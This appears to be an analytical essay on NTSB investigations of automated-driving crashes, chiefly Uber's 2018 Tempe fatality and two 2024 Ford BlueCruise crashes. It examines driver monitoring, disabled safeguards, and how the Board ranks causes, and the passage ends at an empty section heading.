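Records from the operator's streaming account show a programme playing from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. Tempe police identified it as the talent show *The Voice* and concluded that the crash would not have happened if she had not been distracted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash* (2018). The operator, who later faced prosecution, told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet used to record software problems. The tablet's data show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes.

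Video from the dashboard camera makes the crash look much harder to avoid than it was, because the camera made the road look darker than a person would have seen it. In the video, Herzberg emerges from the dark only about two seconds before the impact, her shoes first and then the bicycle's wheel rims. NTSB investigators who visited at the same time of night found that the streetlights would have lit her path well enough for the operator to detect her.

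Four nights after the crash, police dressed an officer in dark clothes like the victim's and stood her with a bicycle near the median. A colleague driving the Uber car at 5 mph could see her from 637 feet away. That distance is best taken as an upper limit, because he was driving slowly and knew what to look for. But a car at 45 mph takes more than nine seconds to cover 637 feet, so a driver could have first seen her from much closer and still had time to react.

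The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, depending on when the operator first looked at her. When the automated system first detected her, the car was finishing a long curve, where drivers do not usually scan outside their own lane. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet away, as Herzberg entered the left through lane. The NTSB calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment.

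This estimate looks cautious. The Board appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time left before the impact. But that remaining time assumes a constant speed, and a car braking to a stop takes about twice as long to cover the same distance. Based on stopping distance, full braking could have started as late as 1.2 seconds before the impact, which would have given the operator about 2.7 seconds from the end of the curve. The operator looked up with one second left, which was too late on either calculation.

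The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the lapse in monitoring that tends to set in when a system rarely fails. There is good evidence for this, as she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had spent 152 hours with the system driving. But complacency may not be the whole explanation, because the programme began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive. Earlier recordings of her might have shown whether this was a habit, but investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any of them before the crash.

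### A known hazard left to one person

Uber knew that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they often encountered such pedestrians. In training, operators also practised on a closed course with motorised dummies and learned to look for people crossing where they should not.

So Uber had prepared its operators for a hazard that it had left out of the software's goals. This could have been a defensible way to test an unfinished system because, as the NTSB wrote, such systems are expected to fail and the risk depends on the other safety layers. But by March 2018, Uber had switched off or weakened several of those layers.

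#### Volvo's automatic braking

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Uber and Volvo said this was necessary because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. No federal rule required either function, so switching them off broke no safety standard.

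Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results call for some caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. They are also better than the system's stated capabilities. According to the NTSB's report, the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when the simulated braking began. It could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist, which would not bring a car from 43 mph to below 10.

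Physical tests provide strong evidence that Volvo's system would at least have softened the impact, but weaker evidence that it would have prevented it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, using the same model of car at the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph.

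#### The second operator

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other monitored the car's route on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then removed the second person and had the driver take the notes on a simpler tablet. It told the NTSB that the change let it put more test cars on the road.

The operator would have found it much harder to stream a television programme unnoticed with a colleague in the next seat, although that colleague might not have seen Herzberg either, especially while looking at a laptop. Removing the second operator also gave the remaining one an extra task that sometimes required looking away from the road.

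#### Cabin video

Uber could review video of its operators after each trip, but supervisors told the NTSB they rarely did. The company said reviews usually followed a report of a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary policy called for dismissal.

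Removing the second operator also weakened this check. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but with only one person in each car, no colleague was there to see a violation. The safety layers were less independent than they might have seemed, because removing one person reduced both the supervision inside the car and the chance that anyone would check the video.

### Uber's safety culture

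The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also traced her prolonged distraction to conditions that Uber had created. Its *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a self-driving division of more than 1,000 people that had a technical team for system safety but no operational safety division, no safety manager and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, handled a safety manager's duties. Staff had Uber's company values for general guidance, including "We make bold bets" and a "bias for action and accountability".

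Uber banned operators from using a handheld phone while driving, and there were posters about the rule beside their lounge in Tempe. The operator very likely knew the rule, although she had signed only a general agreement to follow the company's policies and nothing specific to phones.

Uber's policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash, but the operator never took one, even though her supervisor came to the scene that night. A police specialist who examined her found no grounds for testing, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor. The missing tests therefore did not contribute to this crash, but they are evidence that Uber did not reliably carry out its own safety policies. Uber also had no fatigue policy, only a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being disciplined.

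The more important gaps that the investigation found at Uber were clearly connected to the crash, even if any investigation after a death would find gaps in a company's paperwork. Uber relied on human attention in the worst emergencies, but it seldom used its cameras to check that operators were paying attention.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day and never resumed them in Arizona. In May it closed its operation there, eliminating about 300 jobs, and hired former Board member Christopher Hart to advise it on safety culture, KQED reported. Uber also reviewed its own procedures and commissioned an outside review, which recommended a safety management system, a company-wide method of identifying risks and checking that the controls on them work.

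Testing restarted in Pittsburgh on 20 December 2018 with these differences:

| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking history | Dropped when the label changed | Kept |
| Pedestrians away from a crosswalk | No assigned goal | Crossing is a possible goal |
| Emergencies | One-second delay and no hard braking merely to soften an impact | No delay, and hard braking even if the car cannot avoid the impact |
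| Limit on braking build-up | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's warning and AEB | Off during automated driving | On |
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Cabin camera | Video that supervisors rarely reviewed | Immediate alerts to the operator and reports to a supervisor |
| Top test speed | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber solved the radar problem by moving its own radars to another frequency, and it worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes. Both obstacles had been real, but the companies overcame them within nine months once they had a strong reason to.

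Uber also ran the recorded crash through software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, which prevented the crash in the simulation. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on the one case its engineers had most reason to study. It does not show how the software would have handled a different pedestrian in an unfamiliar position.

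The same caution applies to Uber's statement that false alarms did not increase after it removed the delay. By then, its cars were driving no faster than 25 mph around a one-mile loop. At that speed they needed much less distance to stop and could wait longer before braking. We cannot tell from this result whether Uber could have removed the delay safely at 45 mph in Tempe.

Uber created a separate safety department and hired people with long experience in safety management, but told the NTSB in May 2019 that the full safety management system would take four or five years. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete the system. Laing (2020) reported in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* that Uber updated its voluntary safety assessment in August 2020 and promised to publish more safety information.

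Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. For speeds above 25 mph, the guidance called for either a second person in the car or extra training for a lone operator. The state's permit scheme was voluntary, but every company testing there had applied.

Arizona did much less. A 2015 order from the governor set up a committee to oversee self-driving cars, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum. The state required no application from companies that kept an operator in the car, so Uber had never had to explain how it would deal with an inattentive one. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but left the requirements for everyone else unchanged, so another company could still test in Arizona the way Uber had when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019. The NTSB recommended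 that Arizona require a risk plan from each company and have experts review it before testing began.

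## The accident report on two Ford BlueCruise crashes, 2024

The NTSB did not send its recommendations after the Williston crash to Ford, which had no Level 2 system at the time. But when Ford introduced BlueCruise in 2021, its hands-free mode had both safeguards the Board had wanted from other manufacturers. It worked only on certain mapped highways, and a camera tracked the driver's eyes. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this mode hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

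### Stationary cars on a highway at night

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication. This may be why he had stopped, but the NTSB could not establish the reason.

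The Ford's driver had a good chance of seeing the Honda. The road was straight and lit, some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and it was in clear view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. She estimated that she did so at least five seconds before the crash, so her car was not blocking the Ford driver's view in those last seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen.

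At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

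She had less time to react than the San Antonio driver. The road's curve and crest left a view of at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at her speed and nearly eight at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars shortly before the crash and may have hidden them until then, much as another vehicle hid the fire engine in the Culver City crash.

### What the camera and radar registered

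The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module, which stores sensor data, recorded nothing about the crash. The Philadelphia car's module stored the last two seconds. Its software combined the camera and radar signals and gave a detected vehicle a confidence score from 0 to 5.

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Moving, 233 feet ahead and about 16 feet to the right | 0 |
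| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 49 feet ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 26 feet ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis, which had already reached the centre lane. For the next second, the software reported no vehicle ahead, although the Elantra was in the Ford's lane, between roughly 165 and 65 feet away. A low-resolution camera image from one second before the impact shows the Elantra and what looks like a person beside it. But the camera's software never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from radar alone.

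AEB needed a confidence level of 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the data do not show whether it sounded. Even full braking from 0.4 seconds before the impact would have cut the car's speed by only about 10 mph. The NTSB assumed braking at 1 g after a delay of 0.2 seconds, which meant the Ford needed about 190 feet to stop. It would have had to start braking 1.8 seconds before the impact, when the software was still registering the Genesis as the vehicle ahead.

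Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph, and both cars were going faster than that, so it would not have helped. AEB was the only automatic protection left. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current camera-and-radar AEB to respond to a stationary vehicle in these crashes, because of the high speed, the darkness and the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles.

The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle. Its evidence is partly indirect, because it did not test a Mach-E at highway speed and relied on Ford's account and the limits of existing tests with a stopped vehicle. The US government's rating programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, tested automatic emergency braking at up to 25 mph. Euro NCAP tested it at up to 50 mph. The Mach-E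 did well in all three tests, but they are weak evidence of how it performs at 72 mph. The Philadelphia data are better evidence, though from only one crash.

Ford owners could not have learned these limits from the manual. It described AEB as working up to the car's top speed and warned that it might perform worse at night. It did not mention any particular difficulty with stationary vehicles, or that cruise control would not slow for them above 65 mph. Tesla's manual for the Culver City car did contain a warning of that kind.

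### How inattentive drivers passed as attentive

Ford's driver monitoring system restarted its five-second countdown to a warning whenever it detected a look at the road, even one lasting only 0.2 seconds. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver's eyes moved as follows:

- Central screen, 1.4 seconds
- Road, 0.4 seconds
- Central screen, 1.6 seconds
- Road, 0.4 seconds
- Central screen, 1.0 second
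- Road, 0.2 seconds

The driver looked at the screen for four of the five seconds, yet the system rated him attentive with medium to high confidence. In principle, a driver could look away 96 per cent of the time without a warning by glancing up for 0.2 seconds just before each five-second limit.

Each glance at the screen was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for in-car devices. The danger was that the San Antonio driver looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds at a time between glances. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard after looking up.

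To get full credit in Euro NCAP's driver monitoring test, a car must add up a driver's short glances away from the road and detect when they total 10 seconds out of 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for an estimated 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a car that met this test should have warned him. It's less clear that he would have responded, since he had already received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the second one.

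In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windshield throughout the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. A still image from two seconds before impact shows her left hand at the top of the steering wheel, holding a dark, straight-edged object that was probably a phone.

Investigators tested whether the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. In November 2024, at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan, they placed a man in a parked 2022 Mach-E and adjusted his position until the camera's view matched the image from the crash. Ford set the monitoring system to run as if BlueCruise were on. The man then looked at markers on and just below the windshield, and at either the top of the steering wheel or a phone he was holding there. The system classified his gaze like this:

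| Where he looked | No phone | Phone held sideways | Phone held upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Not tested | Not tested |
| Phone | Not tested | Windshield | Windshield |
| Windshield, left and right | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Below the windshield, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Below the windshield, left | Instruments | Alternated between the two | Instruments |

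The system measured the direction of his gaze well, but it could not detect what he was looking at. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. More accurate eye tracking alone would not solve this, because the phone and the road lie in almost the same direction.

The test involved one man, three inches taller than the Philadelphia driver, in a stationary car. It shows that the error can happen, but not that she was looking at her phone. Police could not download the phone's data, and her records show no call or text at the time of the crash. Alcohol could also explain why she faced the road without reacting. The NTSB also inferred that she relied too much on the automation. The evidence for this is weaker than in the San Antonio crash, because she had switched to hands-free mode only 86 seconds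 before the crash and investigators do not know how familiar she was with BlueCruise.

Ford had not designed the camera system to detect impairment. A separate Ford function monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness and reduced alertness, so it cannot work while BlueCruise is steering. Congress had given the Department of Transportation until November 2024 to issue a rule requiring new cars to have technology to prevent impaired driving. The department missed the deadline, and the NTSB repeated an earlier recommendation that new cars be able to detect when a driver is impaired by alcohol and prevent or limit their driving.

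### Speed control and optional safeguards

The Philadelphia car had Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which finds the speed limit from road signs and a map and adjusts the cruising speed to match. This might have slowed the car, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Those who switched it on could also set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone.

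The NTSB inferred that the driver had not switched this function on, because the car was going more than 20 mph over the limit. The inference holds only if the camera had read the work-zone signs, because the car's map still gave a limit of 55 mph, and the function would then have allowed 75 mph. Ford's cars do not record whether the function is on or what speed limit it detects, so the data can't show whether it was on.

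The Board named the lack of a link between speed control and automation as one of the contributing factors in the Philadelphia crash, and the evidence for this is strong. Ford's cruise control can respond to stationary vehicles at 45 mph, and the car's AEB had done well in tests at a range of speeds that included 45 mph. A lower speed would also have given the driver more time to react.

BlueCruise also did not adjust for the work zone. The lanes were narrower than usual but still wide enough for hands-free driving, and the lower speed limit neither reduced the permitted cruising speed nor made distraction warnings come earlier. The Board criticised this, along with a design that let drivers switch off AEB and keep using BlueCruise. AEB was on in both crashes, so that option did not contribute to either, but it lets drivers remove a safeguard when they may be paying the least attention.

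Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. The NTSB ruled out mechanical defects in both cars as a factor, but it mainly criticized how Ford had designed the system, and Ford's reply does not address that criticism. The BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car also failed to record any data. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, although police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash.

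The Board credited Ford with limiting hands-free driving to mapped highways and tracking drivers' eyes. IIHS and Consumer Reports had rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, so its weaknesses are unlikely to be Ford's alone. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*, NTSB chair Homendy complained that US manufacturers design and test such systems to their own standards. She added that she avoids the lane-centring function in her own Subaru because "I will get distracted."

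### Crashes that Ford did not know about

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB, which had heard of it when a state police officer asked for help. Both cars could send data to Ford wirelessly, but the main data programmes, which Ford had set up to evaluate BlueCruise, did not report whether an airbag had deployed. The Philadelphia car also placed an automatic emergency call, but the data Ford received from it did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

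NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes involving partial automation, but a company cannot report a crash it doesn't know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such incidents, about 85 per cent of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine manufacturers reported fewer than 10 each. Tesla had learned of 83 per cent of its incidents through wireless data from its cars. The number of cars each company has on the road and how much people use the automation may explain some of the gap, but the NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. A manufacturer's low count may therefore reflect its data collection more than its safety.

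Even when a crash is reported, investigators may have little data to examine. Federal rules require a car's event data recorder to store data such as speed and braking, but not whether automation was on. In 2024, NHTSA extended the required recording time from 5 to 20 seconds without adding automation data, and in 2025 it dropped a plan to consider adding them. Ford stored its BlueCruise data voluntarily, but investigators needed the company's help to read them. Without that help, they could not have confirmed that either car was in BlueCruise mode. Since July 2024, the European Union has required recorders in all new passenger cars to capture the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems.

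### The recommendations and the federal braking standard

The Board issued six new recommendations on 31 March 2026. It asked Ford to make its monitoring system detect repeated short glances and objects in the driver's line of sight, and to warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to set tighter speed tolerances. Both recommendations apply only to new vehicles, so they would not change the Mach-Es already on the road.

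The Board asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, recording of automation data and automatic notice to manufacturers after a serious crash. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds. The Board had first asked for automation data nine years earlier, after the Williston crash. It now closed those earlier recommendations, classifying the response to them as unacceptable, and replaced them with new ones. SAE International had never replied to the Board's request for help developing driver monitoring standards, and the Board closed that request too.

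Drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with BlueCruise, according to Dnistran in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. That total is weak evidence of safety, because Ford took weeks to learn of two fatal crashes. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that in December 2026 Ford announced a second generation of the system for a pickup due in 2027. The pickup will steer itself from a highway's on-ramp to its off-ramp under the driver's supervision. That may make driver monitoring more important, because research cited by the NTSB found that drivers did considerably more unrelated tasks with newer systems that steered for longer without interruption.

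Federal rules have moved further on emergency braking. NHTSA's 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB), FMVSS 127, would have required a car travelling through the Philadelphia work zone at 45 mph to avoid the Elantra altogether. Both Fords were going faster than 62 mph. Above that speed, the standard requires only that AEB activate before the impact and sets no minimum reduction in speed.

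The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard 146 feet away. The risk of serious or fatal injury would fall from about 76 per cent to under 1 per cent. But a car that braked only at the last instant would also comply.

NHTSA made minor corrections to its automatic emergency braking standard in November 2024 and denied other requests for changes, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. By April 2026, litigation and a regulatory freeze had left manufacturers unsure when or in what form it would take effect, as Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) explained in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

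In November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). This is consistent with what Ford told the NTSB about current systems. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension "an unnecessary delay". It found the extension hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the rollout of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

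## How the accident reports divide causal responsibility

In each of the seven crashes described so far, the automation failed to brake in time for what was in front of it. Yet only the Board's probable cause statement on Mountain View begins with an error by the driving software, while the others begin with what people did or failed to do.

The table below gives the Board's conclusions on those crashes and on a minor one in Las Vegas. The rows for San Antonio and Philadelphia are based on the summary of findings in the NTSB's report on the BlueCruise crashes.

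| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors | Where the perception failure appears | New recommendations to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Truck driver's failure to yield; car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot design that allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's guidance | Not in the statement | Department of Transportation, NHTSA, makers of Level 2 systems, two trade associations |
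| Las Vegas, 2017 | Truck driver's backing into an alley, expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away | Shuttle attendant not in a position to take manual control | There was none | Nobody |
| Culver City, 2018 | Driver's inattention and overreliance; Autopilot design that allowed disengagement; use against Tesla's guidance | None | Not in the statement | Nobody |
| Tempe, 2018 | Operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because of her phone | Uber's risk assessment, oversight and handling of complacency; then the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight | In the findings, as a limitation Uber did not manage | NHTSA, Arizona, an association of state vehicle agencies, Uber |
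| Mountain View, 2018 | Autopilot's steering into the gore; driver's lack of response due to distraction and overreliance | Ineffective driver monitoring; the damaged attenuator made the injuries worse | At the start of the probable cause | Department of Transportation, NHTSA, the workplace safety regulator, SAE International, Tesla, Apple, makers of portable devices |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Truck driver's failure to yield; car driver's inattention due to overreliance | Autopilot's design; Tesla's failure to limit where it worked; NHTSA's failure to develop a check on such limits | Not in the statement | Nobody |
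| San Antonio, 2024 | Driver's failure to respond, due to distraction by the car's screen and overreliance | Possibly the other driver's impairment by alcohol | In the findings, as beyond what the car's collision avoidance could handle | Department of Transportation, NHTSA, Ford |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Driver's failure to respond, due to impairment, disengagement and speeding | No link between speed control and automation, among others | As for San Antonio | As for San Antonio |

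### The Las Vegas shuttle

The Las Vegas crash is the one case in which the automation detected the hazard and stopped for it. On 8 November 2017, a driverless shuttle made by the French company Navya was on its first day of carrying passengers when it came upon a delivery truck backing into an alley. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), the shuttle tracked the truck from 45 metres away, began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about three metres short, the distance its makers had programmed for any obstacle. The truck kept reversing, and 11 seconds later its front tyre hit the shuttle, but nobody was hurt.

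A driver in an ordinary car could have sounded the horn or backed away. The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals, and the attendant needed a hand-held controller to use the horn or drive manually. The controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the shuttle, so he and the passengers waved at the truck driver instead. The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. He then turned to watch a pedestrian in the alley.

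The Board's causal statement lists as a contributing factor that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. It does not mention Keolis, the company that ran the shuttle, although Keolis was largely responsible for this. Keolis had told NHTSA that attendants would be placed where they could take control if needed, but its policy was that manual mode was not for emergencies. After the crash, it told attendants to keep the controller available throughout each trip.

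### The test of an attentive person

To find out whether inattention helped cause a crash, investigators use a counterfactual test, asking whether an attentive person would have avoided it. In Las Vegas, they put the truck back in roughly its crash position and used objects of the right height and width to represent the shuttle. An investigator sitting in the cab could see parts of the substitute shuttle through the windows and in the mirrors. In Tempe, they checked how well the streetlights lit the pedestrian's path and calculated how late the operator could have braked.

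This test can show that inattention mattered, but not that it mattered most, because other changes might also have prevented the crash. Volvo's simulations suggest that its emergency braking would probably have prevented the death in Tempe if Uber had left it on. The crash also would not have happened if Elaine Herzberg had used the crosswalk.

Judging by the eight statements, the Board usually lists first the people whose actions came closest to the impact, then the companies and agencies that shaped those actions. One good reason for this order is that evidence tends to be strongest close to the crash. A camera recorded the Tempe operator looking down, but nobody can be sure that a better safety culture would have kept her off her phone. However, fixing the last failure before a crash may not be the most useful way to prevent another.

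The Board does not apply this order consistently. In its statements on Williston and Delray Beach, it lists the truck driver's failure to yield first. In Tempe, the pedestrian also broke state law by crossing where she did, but the Board lists her crossing after Uber's failings. One possible reason is that Uber was testing an unfinished system on public roads and should have planned for people who cross away from crosswalks. However, Tesla could also have foreseen that trucks would pull out across a highway.

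The Board also classified Autopilot's design differently from crash to crash. It called the design a contributing factor at Williston, part of the probable cause at Culver City, and a contributing factor again at Delray Beach. The three crashes differed, but the Board's complaint in each was much the same, that the design let drivers stop paying attention. *New concerns about over-reliance on driver assistance systems* (2019), an article by the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, describes both the Culver City driver's inattention and Autopilot's design as contributing factors. This misses the Board's ranking, but it is hard to say whether that matters to a reader.

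### A technical limit as a condition to manage

The NTSB usually accepts a known weakness in perception as a given and asks who should have allowed for it. The ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated cars following Tesla crash investigation* lists the NTSB's Williston findings, including a warning that the risk of misuse remains if a system does not restrict itself to the conditions it was designed for. Similarly, the NTSB judged that the cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not have prevented the BlueCruise crashes, and it aimed most of its criticism at how Ford had managed drivers and speed.

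This approach is a practical way to prevent crashes, because a safety board can ask a company to cap speeds or monitor the driver's eyes, but it can't make perception perfect by recommending it. However, the approach groups a problem that was hard for the whole industry in 2024, detecting a stopped car at 70 mph, with a choice specific to Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's tracking history whenever her label changed. Uber reversed that choice within months.

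The NTSB described the failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path as one of the Tempe system's "functional limitations", and said Uber had not managed the risk they posed. None of the Board's six recommendations deals with classification or path prediction. Uber had already fixed the fault, so a recommendation to Uber would have achieved little. But other developers could have made the same design choice, and the Board did not ask them to check.

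Mountain View is the exception, because the Board's probable cause lists Autopilot's steering into the gore area first, before the driver's failure to respond. This is probably because the automation created the danger. The Mountain View car was safely in its lane until Autosteer steered it out, whereas the trucks at Williston and Delray Beach would have been in the road whatever the Tesla did.

Even so, the line between causing a danger and failing to respond to one is not clear. At Culver City, the Tesla sped up from 21 to 31 mph towards a parked fire engine, and the statement does not mention the acceleration. The Board may have seen this as cruise control doing what the driver had asked, since he had set it to 80 mph. The distinction would then be between a malfunction and a correct response to a bad instruction, but the Board attributes the steering error at Mountain View to Autopilot's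 limitations rather than to a malfunction.

### One sentence on the operator, eleven findings on Uber

The Tempe crash report has the widest gap between the leading cause and the rest of the findings. The Board states the probable cause in one sentence about the operator and her phone, then lists three failings by Uber that were "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".

The NTSB reached 19 findings about the crash, and 11 of them concern Uber and its system. Three of those 11 describe improvements Uber made afterwards rather than faults. Three more findings concern state and federal oversight, two concern the operator's inattention and one concerns the pedestrian. In the remaining two, the NTSB judged the emergency response adequate and ruled out factors such as fatigue. It addressed two of its six recommendations to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to the association of state vehicle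 agencies and one to Uber.

The Board also traced the operator's distraction to conditions that Uber had created, so the leading cause was partly an effect of a factor listed below it. The list does not rank the factors by influence, although the terms "probable cause" and "contributing" suggest that it does.

### Criticism of a leading cause

The person at the top of such a list may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over what it did, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Two of her main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of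 Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, attention settled on the operators' errors, although automation had shaped what they knew and could do.

Across the eight crashes, her idea best fits the Las Vegas attendant. He supervised a vehicle that he could stop but not easily move, company policy discouraged him from trying to move it, and the Board's statement lists him as the only contributor. The idea fits the Philadelphia driver least well, because she chose to drive after drinking and to go 27 mph over the limit.

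The Tempe operator is somewhere in between. She had more than minimal control over the car, because she had a brake pedal, enough light to see by and probably enough time. But she had no control over Uber's decisions to remove her colleague, switch off Volvo's braking and leave her without a timely alert. Those decisions made her attention almost the only safeguard against hitting a pedestrian, and none of them appear in the first sentence of the causal statement.

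Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a broader objection. She rejects the search for a leading cause altogether. In her view, safety is a control problem: people, companies, regulators and machines each place limits on what others do, and an accident means that those controls were inadequate. Her method, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), has five main steps:

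1. Describe the accident, the hazard behind it and the limits that should have prevented it.
2. Map who or what was supposed to control the hazard, including the information each received.
3. Ask what each part of that structure did, and why it seemed reasonable at the time.
4. Look for problems across the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual changes in practice.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

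The evidence from Tempe can be arranged as a chain of control without adding any facts. The hazard was a test car hitting someone on the road. Arizona was supposed to control Uber, Uber its operators, and the operator the car. Each needed information about what it was supposed to control, but received little. Arizona did not require an application from companies that kept an operator on board. Uber recorded its operators but rarely watched the video. The operator got no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

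The third step changes the division of responsibility most. The operator's long experience on the route suggested that the car would cope, and Uber had practical reasons for putting only one person in each car. These explanations don't excuse the operator or Uber, but they suggest that replacing the operator under the same arrangements would have left much of the danger in place.

CAST has drawbacks too. When an analysis finds that every part of the system contributed, it can be harder to tell which failure mattered more or who should act first. The findings also depend on where the analyst stops, since the Tempe map could be extended to Congress, Uber's investors or the designers of the road. The Board's approach has a firmer boundary, though the Tempe report shows that it can still include a state government.

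### Does the Board blame anyone?

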